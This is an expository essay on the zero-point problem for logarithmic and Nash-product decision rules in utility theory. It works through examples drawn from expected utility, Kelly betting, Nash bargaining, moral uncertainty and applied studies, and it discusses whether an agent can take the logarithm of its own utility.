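# The zero-point problem for logarithmic and Nash-product decision rules

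## Background: expected utility, the logarithmic rule and the Nash product

The zero-point problem arises in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will bring. The agent may be a person, a committee, or someone who is torn between several moral theories and wants a decision that takes account of all of them. Under the standard rule, the agent assigns a numerical utility to every possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The choice is the same whichever outcome is assigned zero. Some other rules multiply utilities or average their logarithms, which makes the choice depend on where the zero lies. Standard utility theory does not specify a zero, so anyone who wants to use one of these rules needs some other basis for setting it.

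### What utility numbers measure

A lottery gives each of several possible outcomes with a stated probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences between lotteries alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We adjust the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the person finds the lottery as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok's utility is therefore 3/4 if we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, and 4 if we assign them 1 and 5.

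The method works only if the agent's preferences hang together, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem sets out what that requires. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
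- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B (with C otherwise) is at least as good as the same chance of A (with C otherwise).

An agent meets all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause, which matters most for what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes u as "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that if u represents the agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The number a sets the unit and b shifts the zero. For example, the second holiday scale is four times the first plus one.

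Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a > 0, changes the expected utility of every lottery from E[u] to aE[u] + b. Because a and b are the same for every lottery, the ranking does not change.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with temperature, which behaves the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68. The second temperature is double the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" has no meaning on either scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18. Averages also convert correctly. The average of 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is 20, and the average of their Fahrenheit equivalents, 50 and 86, is 68. Physicists eventually found an absolute zero of temperature, but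 the four axioms provide no equivalent for utility.

They also don't show how one person's utilities compare with another's. Two people may rank the holidays the same way, and even agree on the 3/4 chance, though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, without further assumptions, neither the levels nor the units of two people's utilities are comparable.

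### The logarithmic rule

Now suppose that somebody has picked a zero: an outcome, a lottery or a level from which to count. The gain of an option is its utility minus the utility of the zero. The logarithmic rule tells the agent to choose the option with the highest expected logarithm of gain. For a lottery that yields gains g₁, g₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is

p₁ ln g₁ + p₂ ln g₂ + …

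There is another way to write the same rule. The geometric expectation of the lottery is

g₁^p₁ × g₂^p₂ × …

which is a geometric mean in which likelier gains count for more. Its logarithm is the score above, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. And since a larger number always has a larger logarithm, the option with the highest geometric expectation is also the option with the highest expected logarithm. Both versions need gains above zero.

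A fair coin toss between a gain of 4 and a gain of 25 has an expected gain of 14.5, so an expected utility maximiser prefers it to a certain gain of 12. The geometric expectation of the toss is the square root of 4 × 25, which is 10, so someone following the logarithmic rule takes the certain 12 (in logarithms, 2.30 against 2.48). People find the rule attractive partly because of this caution. Someone following it gives up some expected gain to avoid a bad result, and gives up more as the bad result approaches zero. The essay *Should we maximize the geometric expectation* considers what ethical decisions would look like if people adopted this rule in place of expected utility.

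The best-known use of an expected logarithm concerns money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips that are right with probability q, bets on them at even odds, and can reinvest the winnings. Staking everything each time maximises the gambler's expected capital. It also guarantees ruin in the long run, since a single wrong tip wipes the gambler out. So let the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of capital instead. After W wins and L losses the starting capital has grown by a factor of

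(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

and the long-run rate of growth per bet is q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f). That rate is highest when f = 2q − 1. A gambler whose tips are right 60 per cent of the time should stake a fifth of the capital on each.

Kelly explained that the logarithm appears because capital multiplies from one bet to the next, so its logarithm is a sum over bets, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. The reason has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. Kelly remarked that if the gambler's wife allowed him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings, he should go back to maximising expected winnings.

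In an older tradition, the logarithm does express the value of money. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, traces this tradition to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed around 1730 that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. Bernoulli's agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser whose utility function is logarithmic in money. In both cases the logarithm applies to a sum of money, which has a zero, the point at which the gambler is broke. The logarithmic rule as defined above applies the logarithm to gains in utility, and it is disputed whether an agent can sensibly do that to its own utility.

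### The Nash product

Multiplying utilities across people goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two people who can benefit by cooperating in several ways, some better for one and some better for the other. Nash gave each person a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function u, which is unique only up to a transformation au + b with a > 0. He then set the utility of no cooperation to zero for both people, which fixes b but leaves a free. Under a few further conditions, the solution must be the available point that maximizes the product of their gains.

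One condition is that no available bargain is better for both people than the solution. A second is that the solution is symmetrical if the situation is symmetrical between them. A third is that removing other possibilities doesn't change the solution, as long as the solution is still available. The possibilities include lotteries between bargains, so the two people may agree to toss a coin.

Nash's own example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution Bill hands over everything but the box and receives everything but the hat. On the utilities that Nash made up for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Compare the trade that differs only in that Bill keeps the ball:

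| | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Nash's solution, Jack's unit changed | 12 | 50 | 62 | 600 |
| Bill keeps the ball, Jack's unit changed | 14 | 40 | 54 | 560 |

In the lower half of the table Jack's utilities are ten times larger, but by the uniqueness clause they still represent the same preferences. A different trade now has the largest sum of gains, while the same trade as before has the largest product, because a change of unit multiplies every product by the same number and so preserves their order. The main attraction of the product is that, unlike the sum, it doesn't require anyone to decide how many of Bill's units equal one of Jack's. Using the product also encourages compromise, since a bargain that leaves one party with almost nothing scores close to zero however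 well the other party does.

The general version has any number of parties and lets some count for more than others. The disagreement point, written d, is the list of zeros, one for each party: d₁ for the first, d₂ for the second and so on. Each party also has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The Nash product of an option x is

(u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × …

where u₁(x) is the first party's expected utility from x. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) credits the weighted form to Harsanyi and Selten in 1972 and to Kalai in 1977. Equal weights give back Nash's original rule. If Bill has a weight of 3/4 and Jack 1/4, Nash's solution scores about 9.6 and the trade in which Bill keeps the ball scores about 10.2, so the ball stays with Bill.

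The Nash solution is the option or lottery with the highest Nash product among those that leave no party below its zero. Without the last condition, with equal weights and the plain product, a trade that left Bill and Jack each 10 below zero would score 100 and beat every trade in the table. The solution always lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries that cannot be improved for one party without loss to another. Swapping only the book for the pen, which gains Bill 8 and Jack 3, is not on the frontier, because the Nash solution gives more to both.

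Here too a sum of logarithms can replace the product. The logarithm of the Nash product is

w₁ ln(u₁(x) − d₁) + w₂ ln(u₂(x) − d₂) + …

and whatever maximises one maximises the other. For the two trades between Bill and Jack, ln 12 + ln 5 is 4.09 and ln 14 + ln 4 is 4.03, which are the logarithms of 60 and 56. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) uses the logarithmic form because it turns the search for the solution into a standard problem of convex optimisation.

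The parties can also be parts of a single agent. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat an agent who is unsure which moral theory is right as if each part were committed to a different theory and the parts were bargaining over what to do. A theory's weight can then be the agent's credence in it, meaning how confident the agent is that it is true. The appeal is the same as with Bill and Jack, since it is hard to compare amounts of what matters on one moral theory with amounts of what matters on another.

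### Two places for a logarithm

With its weights written as exponents, the Nash product has the same form as the geometric expectation, with parties in place of outcomes and weights in place of probabilities. The two are easy to confuse, but they apply the logarithm at different stages. The logarithmic rule for a single agent takes the logarithm of each possible outcome of the agent's lottery and then averages, whereas the Nash product applies the logarithm to each party's expected utility, calculated in the ordinary way.

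The logarithmic rule and the Nash product can disagree because the first takes logarithms before averaging over outcomes, while the second averages each person's gains before multiplying them. Suppose a coin toss decides which of Bill and Jack gains 9 while the other gains 1, and the alternative is a certain gain of 4 for each. If Bill applied the logarithmic rule to his own prospects, he would reject the toss, because its geometric expectation for him is the square root of 9 × 1, or 3, which is less than 4. Jack would reject it for the same reason. But the Nash product recommends the toss, because their expected gains are 5 each and 5 × 5 is greater than 4 × 4.

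The Nash product also ranks the toss above either of its possible results, since each result scores only 9 × 1. The independence axiom rules out preferring a lottery to all of its possible outcomes, so no expected utility maximiser has such a preference. Bill and Jack each satisfy the four axioms, but the pair does not if it follows the Nash product.

Scott Garrabrant defends this consequence and would give up the independence axiom. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of online posts, groups Nash bargaining, Kelly betting and several other techniques under one name, on the grounds that all of them tend to maximise a geometric expectation. On this account, someone who did not know which of the parties they were going to be, and who took a geometric rather than an ordinary average over the possibilities, would maximise the Nash product. Garrabrant compares this result with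 utilitarianism, which adds utilities up. Both rules need weights for the parties. The Nash product also needs a zero point for each party, but no common unit of utility. Utilitarianism needs the common unit but not the zeros, because moving one party's zero adds the same constant to the total for every option.

So the product removes the need for one missing quantity but requires another, a zero point for each party. At the start of the series, Garrabrant suggested that a party's zero should stand for some achievable default state of the world, so that everybody can end up at or above it, but did not develop the idea further. In the last post, of 21 December 2022, Garrabrant admitted to not having drawn attention to the flaws in the series' argument, and named one of them in a parenthesis: "Where do the zero points come from?"

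## What the zero does in a logarithm or a product

Garrabrant's question needs an answer because logarithms and products respond to a shift of the scale in a way that averages do not. The proof takes a few lines. Take a lottery with gains g₁, g₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and multiply every gain by the same positive number a. Since ln(ag) = ln a + ln g, and the probabilities add up to 1, the expected logarithm becomes

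ln a + (p₁ ln g₁ + p₂ ln g₂ + …)

Every lottery's score rises by the same amount, ln a, so their order stays as it was. Now add a positive number b to every gain instead. The logarithm of a gain g rises by

ln(g + b) − ln g = ln(1 + b/g)

which is large when g is small and small when g is large. A lottery with some poor outcomes gets a bigger lift than a lottery without them, and may overtake it. Expected gains all rise by the same b, so their order cannot change.

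The Nash product behaves in the same way. A change in one party's unit leaves the order of the products as it was, as the barter between Bill and Jack showed. Adding b to the gains of one of two equally weighted parties has a different effect:

(g₁ + b) × g₂ = g₁g₂ + bg₂

The extra term depends on the other party's gain, which varies between options. In the barter, the product was 60 for Nash's solution and 56 for the trade in which Bill keeps the ball. Adding 3 to each of Jack's gains changes the products to 12 × 8 = 96 and 14 × 7 = 98, so Bill keeps the ball.

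For a single agent, consider a fair coin toss between utilities of 1 and 9, with a sure 4 as the alternative:

| Added to every utility | Coin toss | Sure thing | Expected utility of the toss | Geometric expectation of the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 or 12.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11 or 19 | 14 | 15 | 14.46 |

An expected utility maximiser prefers the toss by one unit in every row. Someone using the logarithmic rule takes the sure thing in the first row and the toss in the last. Their preference switches at a shift of s = 3.5, where (1 + s)(9 + s) equals (4 + s)². Adding 10 raises the logarithm of the toss's worse outcome by 2.40 and that of its better outcome by 0.75, an average of 1.57, but raises the logarithm of the sure thing by only 1.25.

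### The zero is an outcome

The calculation behind the table measures from 0, and the last row assigns 0 to a different outcome. This is why the logarithmic rule seems to give different advice depending on how someone writes down the same preferences, which would make the rule useless if it were true.

Suppose that the outcome with utility 0 in the first row is staying at home. Adding 10 to the whole scale gives staying at home a utility of 10, and the gains over staying at home are still 1, 9 and 4. The advice changes only if the agent goes on counting from the number 0, which now stands for something ten units worse than staying at home. The cure is to name the outcome d from which the agent counts and to write every gain as u(x) − u(d). If v = au + b is another scale for the same preferences, then

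v(x) − v(d) = a(u(x) − u(d))

Subtracting d cancels the shift b, because d shifts by b too. Only the unit a remains, and it doesn't affect the ranking given by a logarithm or a product.

Temperature works the same way. "Twice as far above the freezing point of water" means the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but "twice as warm" does not.

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves define the Nash solution without assuming that any moral theory's scale has a privileged zero. On their account, a theory places each option at a level, and these levels have numerical values only once someone picks a scale. Levels themselves can't be multiplied, so the definition takes any permissible scale for each theory and applies the Nash product to differences from the disagreement point. The solution is the same on every permissible scale.

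The preprint *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) concludes that bargainers must not shift their utilities at all. It assigns 8 to a bike and 2 to a book and observes that adding 5 to both changes their ratio from 4 to 1 into 13 to 7. It also argues that a shift can turn a good trade into a bad one. Swapping two books for a bike brings a gain of 8 − 4 = 4, but after the addition the bike counts for 13 and the two books for 14. This argument mistakenly adds the 5 once for each item. The outcomes of a barter are whole collections of goods, and adding 5 once to the utility of each collection leaves the gain from the swap at 4. The figures 8 and 2 are already gains, since each measures having the item against not having it.

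Once d is fixed, the ratio of two gains can be read as a probability. If y is better than x and x is better than d, the ratio of x's gain to y's gain is the probability p at which x is exactly as good as a lottery that yields y with probability p and d otherwise. In the holiday example, with gains measured from Amsterdam, Bangkok's gain is 3/4 of Cardiff's, which matches the 3/4 chance of Cardiff in the traveller's lottery.

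The logarithmic rule uses only these ratios. If gains in the coin example are measured from staying at home, the sure thing has 4/9 of the gain from the coin's better side, and the worse side has 1/9. The toss scores the square root of 1/9, or 0.33, and the sure thing scores 0.44, so the rule favors the sure thing. If gains are measured from the outcome ten units worse, the fractions are 14/19 and 11/19, and the rule favors the toss, by 0.76 to 0.74. Both calculations are meaningful, as answers to different questions.

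The probabilities come from preferences that obey the four axioms, and each party to a Nash product has such preferences. An agent that applied the logarithmic rule to its own prospects would choose any sure gain over any lottery with a chance of d, however small that chance was. The sizes of its gains would therefore have to come from something other than its preferences between lotteries.

The choice of outcome for d remains open. This question came up in the comments on one of Garrabrant's posts, where a reader objected that geometric averages make sense only for quantities that cannot be negative, while utility can be negative. Another replied that a bounded utility function is "one affine transform away" from being usable, because if utility never falls below some level, adding a large enough constant makes every value positive. A third asked how much to add, since the advice depends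 on the constant. The third reader was right. Some shift will always work for a bounded utility function, but every larger shift works too. In the coin example, adding nothing and adding 10 both leave every number positive but lead to opposite choices.

### The argument that no outcome is privileged

Perhaps no outcome could be the right zero. One argument for this could use a principle from Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025), a paper that aims to compare gambles whose expected utility is undefined. Goodsell imagines four outcomes called Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven. Coal is as good as a 1/4 chance of Heaven with Death otherwise, which puts it a quarter of the way from Death to Heaven, and Cake is halfway. Four other outcomes (Bread, Cake, Pie and Earthly Utopia) are closer together in value but spaced in the same proportions. According to the principle, Positive Affine Invariance, replacing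 each outcome in the first set with its counterpart in the second never changes which of two lotteries is better.

The logarithmic rule breaks this principle. Suppose Death is at 0, Coal at 25, Bread at 37.5, Cake at 50, Earthly Utopia at 87.5 and Heaven at 100. Someone choosing between Coal for certain and a coin toss between Death and Heaven takes Coal, because the toss has a geometric expectation of 0. After the substitution, the choice is between Cake for certain and a coin toss between Bread and Earthly Utopia. The same person now takes the toss, because its geometric expectation is 57.3 and Cake's is 50.

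Applied to the zero, the argument runs as follows:

1. For the purpose of comparing lotteries, all that matters about outcomes is their order and the ratios of the differences between them.
2. So the comparison of two lotteries depends only on those ratios, that order and the probabilities.
3. Replacing every outcome with one that is better by the same amount leaves the order and the ratios as they were.
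4. So such a replacement never reverses a comparison.
5. Wherever the zero is fixed, the logarithmic rule reverses some comparisons under such a replacement, as when 1, 9 and 4 become 11, 19 and 14.

If all this is right, no fixed zero is correct, because the rule is wrong with any of them.

The uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not establish Positive Affine Invariance. The clause concerns assigning different numbers to the same outcomes, whereas the principle concerns replacing those outcomes with different ones in the same pattern. A logarithmic rule that sets its zero at a named outcome is unaffected by any relabelling but still violates the principle. Goodsell criticizes Easwaran for moving from the clause to the principle as if no further argument were needed.

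For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, expected utility theory implies the principle, but a defender of the logarithmic rule has already given up expected utility theory. The argument therefore depends on whether its first step is plausible in its own right. Goodsell thinks it is, because anyone who denies it must hold that some further, so far unrecognised feature of outcomes bears on choices. Goodsell finds it "very odd" to accept such a theory.

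One way for a defender to deny this is to name a further feature that sets zero apart from other levels. With money, a gambler who is broke cannot bet again, which is true at no other level of wealth. For wellbeing, zero might be the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A reader commenting on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* thought the rule right for wealth but wrong for welfare or strength of desire, arguing that there is no obvious limit to how bad an outcome can be. A neutral point wouldn't help much there, because many outcomes would lie below it.

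Another reply is that value has a floor. Goodsell assumes that some outcome occupies every level of utility, however low. Suppose instead that there is a worst outcome and no best one. Then adding a constant no longer maps the whole set of outcomes onto itself, since nothing moves into the lowest places. The only replacements that preserve the proportions and cover the whole set are those that multiply every distance from the worst outcome by the same factor. If value is measured from the worst outcome, the logarithmic rule gives the same rankings after any of these replacements. The rule then satisfies Positive Affine Invariance as stated, but the intuition behind that principle is harder to answer. The toss between 11 and 19 still has the same pattern as the toss between 1 and 9, and the defender has to explain why the distance to an outcome that neither toss can produce should matter.

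The problem is easier to answer in bargaining, where the disagreement point represents what will happen if the parties fail to agree. This is a fact about their situation and need not be special in any other way. If every outcome improves by the same amount, including the one that follows a failure to agree, the gains are unchanged and so is the Nash solution. If only the available bargains improve, each party has more to lose from a breakdown, so the solution can change. Rules whose zero moves with the options, such as the worst result that any of them could bring, also respect the symmetry, but they make the choice between two options depend on what else is available. The argument is therefore strongest against a single agent who uses a fixed zero and has no one to bargain with.

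The consequences for this agent are clearer when the shift comes from something outside its control. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* discusses this as a question of background independence. An expected utility maximiser who counts lives equally values rescuing ten people the same whether they live among eight billion others or are the last ten alive. Under the logarithmic rule, the rescue counts for much more in the second case because it is a larger proportional change. The essay reports Wilkinson's objection that if distant aliens have moral weight, someone following the rule could have reason to spend heavily on astrobiology before making a decision that affects only people on Earth.

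According to the essay, this is not absurd, since a risk to ten people seems graver when only ten are left. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is not proportional to the number of lives will also be sensitive to the background, as the essay says, but only if the aliens' existence changes how much ten lives on Earth add to total utility. Someone following the logarithmic rule responds to the aliens even when they add the same constant to every outcome.

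### Outcomes at the zero

So far every gain has been positive. If we subtract 1 from each utility in the coin example, the toss is between 0 and 8, and the alternative is a sure 3. The toss now has a geometric expectation of zero, however large the other prize is, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The same is true of any lottery with even a tiny chance of a zero outcome. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of zero, with a gain of a million otherwise, scores less than a certain gain of a thousandth.

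This breaks the continuity axiom. Given the zero outcome, a small gain and a large gain, continuity requires some mixture of the zero outcome and the large gain to be exactly as good as the small gain. But every mixture with any chance of the zero outcome scores 0, which is worse than the small gain, and the only other option is the large gain for certain, which is better.

The jump also occurs only at values extremely close to zero. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of a gain of one trillionth, and otherwise a gain of 1, has a geometric expectation within 0.003 per cent of 1. If the smaller gain is zero instead, the geometric expectation is 0. An agent following the rule would therefore need to know exactly where the zero lies, because a tiny error could make an almost ideal option seem unacceptable, or the reverse.

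Opinions differ on how damaging this is. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* notes that an agent who refuses any risk of the zero outcome will, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, end up worse off than if it had taken the risk. The essay treats this as nearly a form of exploitation, but a commenter disagreed because a true money pump makes the agent lose for certain. The essay also compares the veto with the opposite fault in expected utility maximisers, who will accept an almost certain loss for a tiny chance of a vast gain, and finds the two about equally unappealing. In the discussion, its writer defended the veto as a convenient way to describe someone who wants to avoid certain states of the world no matter what.

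That defence works only if the zero is at those states. One of the essay's examples is a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second, fully populated Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one, in a universe with no other life. If the zero is the empty universe, someone following the rule would refuse the gamble at any odds short of certainty. If the zero is instead a universe full of suffering, which is worse than an empty one, the same person is still cautious but will accept the gamble at good enough odds. They accept it at 51 per cent once the zero is a little more than 24 times as far below the empty universe as this Earth is above it.

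A related difficulty is that every option can end up tied. Many philosophers advise against giving any possible event a probability of exactly zero. An agent that followed this advice would assign every option some chance of the zero outcome, so every option would score 0 and the rule would offer no guidance. The essay suggests replacing the zero with a small positive number ε and comparing options as ε approaches zero. If two options have chances p and q of the zero outcome, the ratio of their scores contains the factor ε^(p−q), which dominates the ratio unless p equals q. So the agent picks the option with the smallest chance of the zero outcome and considers the remaining gains only to break ties. The agent can now rank its options, but the veto remains in another form, since no improvement elsewhere can make up for the slightest increase in that chance.

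The Nash product is less severe because it uses expected gains. A one-in-a-billion chance that the deal falls through barely lowers Bill's expected gain, and therefore the product. An option scores zero only if some party's expected gain is zero, and scores change smoothly as the probabilities change. Among options that leave everybody at or above zero, the Nash product therefore satisfies continuity, although it violates independence.

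### Outcomes below the zero

If we subtract 2 from the original utilities, the toss is between −1 and 7. Since −1 has no real logarithm, the toss has no score. A product of expected gains always has a value, but the value can be perverse. Two losses have a positive product, so Bill and Jack scored 100 when each ended up 10 below zero. With one loss and one gain, an improvement that harms nobody can lower the score. For example, gains of −1 and 5 have a product of −5, and doubling the second party's gain lowers the product to −10.

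The usual fix is to exclude options that fall below a zero, as the Nash solution does. That makes sense if the parties are free to walk away, since nobody would accept a bargain that left them below their zero. But raising a zero can then eliminate an option, and if the zeros are high enough, no options are left. Exclusion is more drastic for a single agent following the logarithmic rule. The agent would have to reject any lottery with the slightest chance of an outcome below the zero, so the veto would cover every outcome below the zero as well as those exactly at it.

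A second repair is to choose the zero so low that nothing lies below it. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) assume a distinguished alternative, called the origin, that is one of the worst states for every individual in society. Gains measured from the origin are never negative, and they prove that a product of these gains meets several criteria of rationality. The veto remains, however, because an option that leaves one person as badly off as the origin still scores zero. The rule is also limited to societies in which some state is among the worst for everyone.

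People who use products and logarithms in practice often adopt a third repair, which is to add a small constant c to every gain so that no score is zero or negative. This moves the zero down by c, so anyone who does it has chosen a zero, even if they only meant to keep the formula from failing. Suppose that a lottery has a 10 per cent chance of bringing nothing and otherwise brings a gain of 100, and that the alternative is a certain gain of 50. With c = 0.001, the lottery has a geometric expectation of about 32, and the certain gain scores higher at about 50. With c = 1, the lottery scores higher, at about 64 against 51. The ranking switches when c is about 0.1. Each of these constants is at most a hundredth of the largest gain, and nothing in the set-up favours one over another.

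### Zeros in practice

Applied work tends to set the zero with little discussion. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked whether people's judgements of a good compromise fit the sum of utilities or the Nash product. They told participants in the United States that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the figures showed how much a proposal would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or how many years it would add to people's lives. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the best compromise.

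In the main set of scenarios, every figure was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product picked different proposals in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, and the researchers drew 18 test cases from these. The four conditions showed participants different charts or none. Each condition had 102 participants and produced 216 responses to the test cases. Without charts, 116 of the 216 responses matched the Nash product's choice, and with charts, between 145 and 165 did. Between 24 and 38 matched the sum's choice. Random guessing would have produced 72 matches for each.

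Participants clearly preferred the product's choice, though they seem to have found the numbers hard to follow without a chart. In control cases where both rules picked the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses agreed with the rules when there was no chart, compared with 85 to 100 when there was one. Participants also preferred the product's choice to that of a sum modified to penalize inequality, at every penalty strength where the two disagreed.

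Whether people were following the Nash product depends on where zero is set. Moore and colleagues put the disagreement point at one in one footnote and mention gains from zero in another. Their formula multiplies the figures as they stand, so in effect it measures gains from no change. If it measured them from one, any proposal that gave some group a 1 would score zero. They kept all figures at one or above because they considered the product degenerate for smaller numbers, but the problem begins only at zero. Expressing the savings in hundreds of dollars, for example, turns 1, 51 and 101 into 0.01, 0.51 and 1.01 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

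In one of the study's scenarios, one proposal gives three groups 1, 101 and 101, and another gives each group 51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. If these figures are extra years of life and everyone already has 40 years left, the total remaining years are 41, 141 and 141 under the unequal proposal and 91 for each group under the equal one. The unequal proposal then has the larger product as well, 815,121 against 753,571. The sum and the product favor the same proposal once the zero is set about 30 years or more below the status quo. A participant who chose the equal proposal would therefore agree with the Nash product if gains are counted from the status quo, but not if years are counted from death. The results support the Nash product only in combination with a particular zero, which the study assumed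 and did not test.

Sometimes the purpose of a score justifies its zero. *Gap Detection* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making language models' answers to open questions less repetitive. The method represents texts as directions in a mathematical space, where similar texts point in similar directions, and searches for new directions with a high product of two scores. Demand measures how closely a direction matches the question. Defensibility is 1 minus the direction's similarity to the nearest existing answer. An exact repetition has a Defensibility of zero, so the product is zero however relevant the answer is, as intended in a method designed to reduce repetition.

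The paper notes that rescaling either score preserves the product's ranking, but does not claim the same for adding a constant. It connects the product to Nash bargaining only on the assumption that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and notes that its set of options may not meet Nash's other conditions. Demand can also be negative, in which case the product falls as Defensibility rises.

The choice of zero can also change which option has the higher product. In a test on marketing claims for water filters, a direction associated with campgrounds and hiking had a Demand of 0.446 and a Defensibility of 0.922, while one associated with portable filters and taps had 0.772 and 0.396. The first has the higher product, 0.41 against 0.31. Adding 1/3 to every Defensibility score would reverse the order, but it would also give an exact copy of an existing claim credit for being different.

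## Whether an agent can take the logarithm of its own utility

A common objection to the logarithmic rule is that an agent cannot apply it to its own utility, because utility is already the quantity whose expected value a consistent agent maximises. If the objection is sound, a single agent doesn't need a zero point, so it has no zero-point problem.

### The redundancy objection

A reader of *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* raised the objection in a few lines. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

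1. An agent's utility function is, by definition, a function whose expectation ranks lotteries as the agent ranks them.
2. An agent following the logarithmic rule ranks lotteries by the expectation of ln(u(x) − u(d)).
3. So ln(u(x) − u(d)) is a utility function for this agent.
4. By the uniqueness clause, the agent's other utility functions are all positive affine transformations of that one, and u is not among them.
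5. So u is not the agent's utility, and the agent is not taking the logarithm of its own utility.

The method that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff can illustrate the fourth step, using three outcomes with gains of 1, 4 and 9. If u were the agent's utility, the agent would find the middle outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/8 chance of the best outcome and a 5/8 chance of the worst, because 4 lies 3/8 of the way from 1 to 9. An agent following the logarithmic rule finds the two equally good only when the chance of the best outcome is ln 4 / ln 9, or about 0.63. Measuring this agent's utility would therefore place the middle outcome 63 per cent of the way from the worst to the best, and would not give 1, 4 and 9.

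Telling an agent to maximise the expected logarithm of its utility therefore doesn't help, whichever way "utility" is read. If "utility" already means the logarithms, the instruction changes nothing. If it means u, the agent has to give up the preferences that u represented, so u no longer describes the agent.

The third step has a gap, since an agent with an outcome exactly at the zero violates continuity and has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. When the essay's writer defended the veto on such outcomes, the reader replied that an agent can't also have states it must achieve no matter what, because a lottery containing both kinds would make no sense. The reader added that allowing only one kind looks arbitrary. The gap disappears when every gain is positive, so a general defence has to reject the first step.

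### Goodness measured without lotteries

In the essay, "utility" means how good an outcome is, which people can judge before they consider any gamble. Two people might agree on how good every outcome is and still choose differently under uncertainty, because one takes the ordinary average of the utilities and the other takes the geometric average. The essay's writer rejects the claim that the second person has a logarithmic utility function, arguing that this would be an odd description when the two had already agreed on the utilities.

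The same reader tested this reply by imagining a programmer who is building a robot to act on the reader's behalf and asks for a list of goodness values. The reader would first want to know how the robot would average them. In the holiday example, Amsterdam has a value of 1, Cardiff has a value of 5, and the traveller considers Bangkok as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A robot that takes ordinary averages needs a value of 4 for Bangkok, while one that takes geometric averages needs 5^(3/4), or about 3.34. The reader concluded that the values depend on the averaging method, and that it is simpler to settle on ordinary averaging and choose the values to fit.

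This is convincing if the traveller already knows which gambles to take and only wants a machine to take them, but it doesn't help one who knows how good the holidays are and wants advice about the gambles. The writer answered that the two of them took different things as basic, which seems right. So the reply depends on whether there are facts, independent of anyone's choices between lotteries, about how much better one outcome is than another.

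Economists and philosophers have argued about this question since the 1970s, in connection with a theorem by John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the overall ranking does too, and that whatever is better for somebody and worse for nobody is better overall. It follows that overall goodness is a sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, suitably scaled. Harsanyi took this as a proof of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, replied that utilitarians add up wellbeing, and that nothing in the theorem connects wellbeing with utilities derived from rankings of lotteries. The logarithm is an increasing transformation, and Weymark points out in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that any increasing transformation of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents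 the same preferences just as well.

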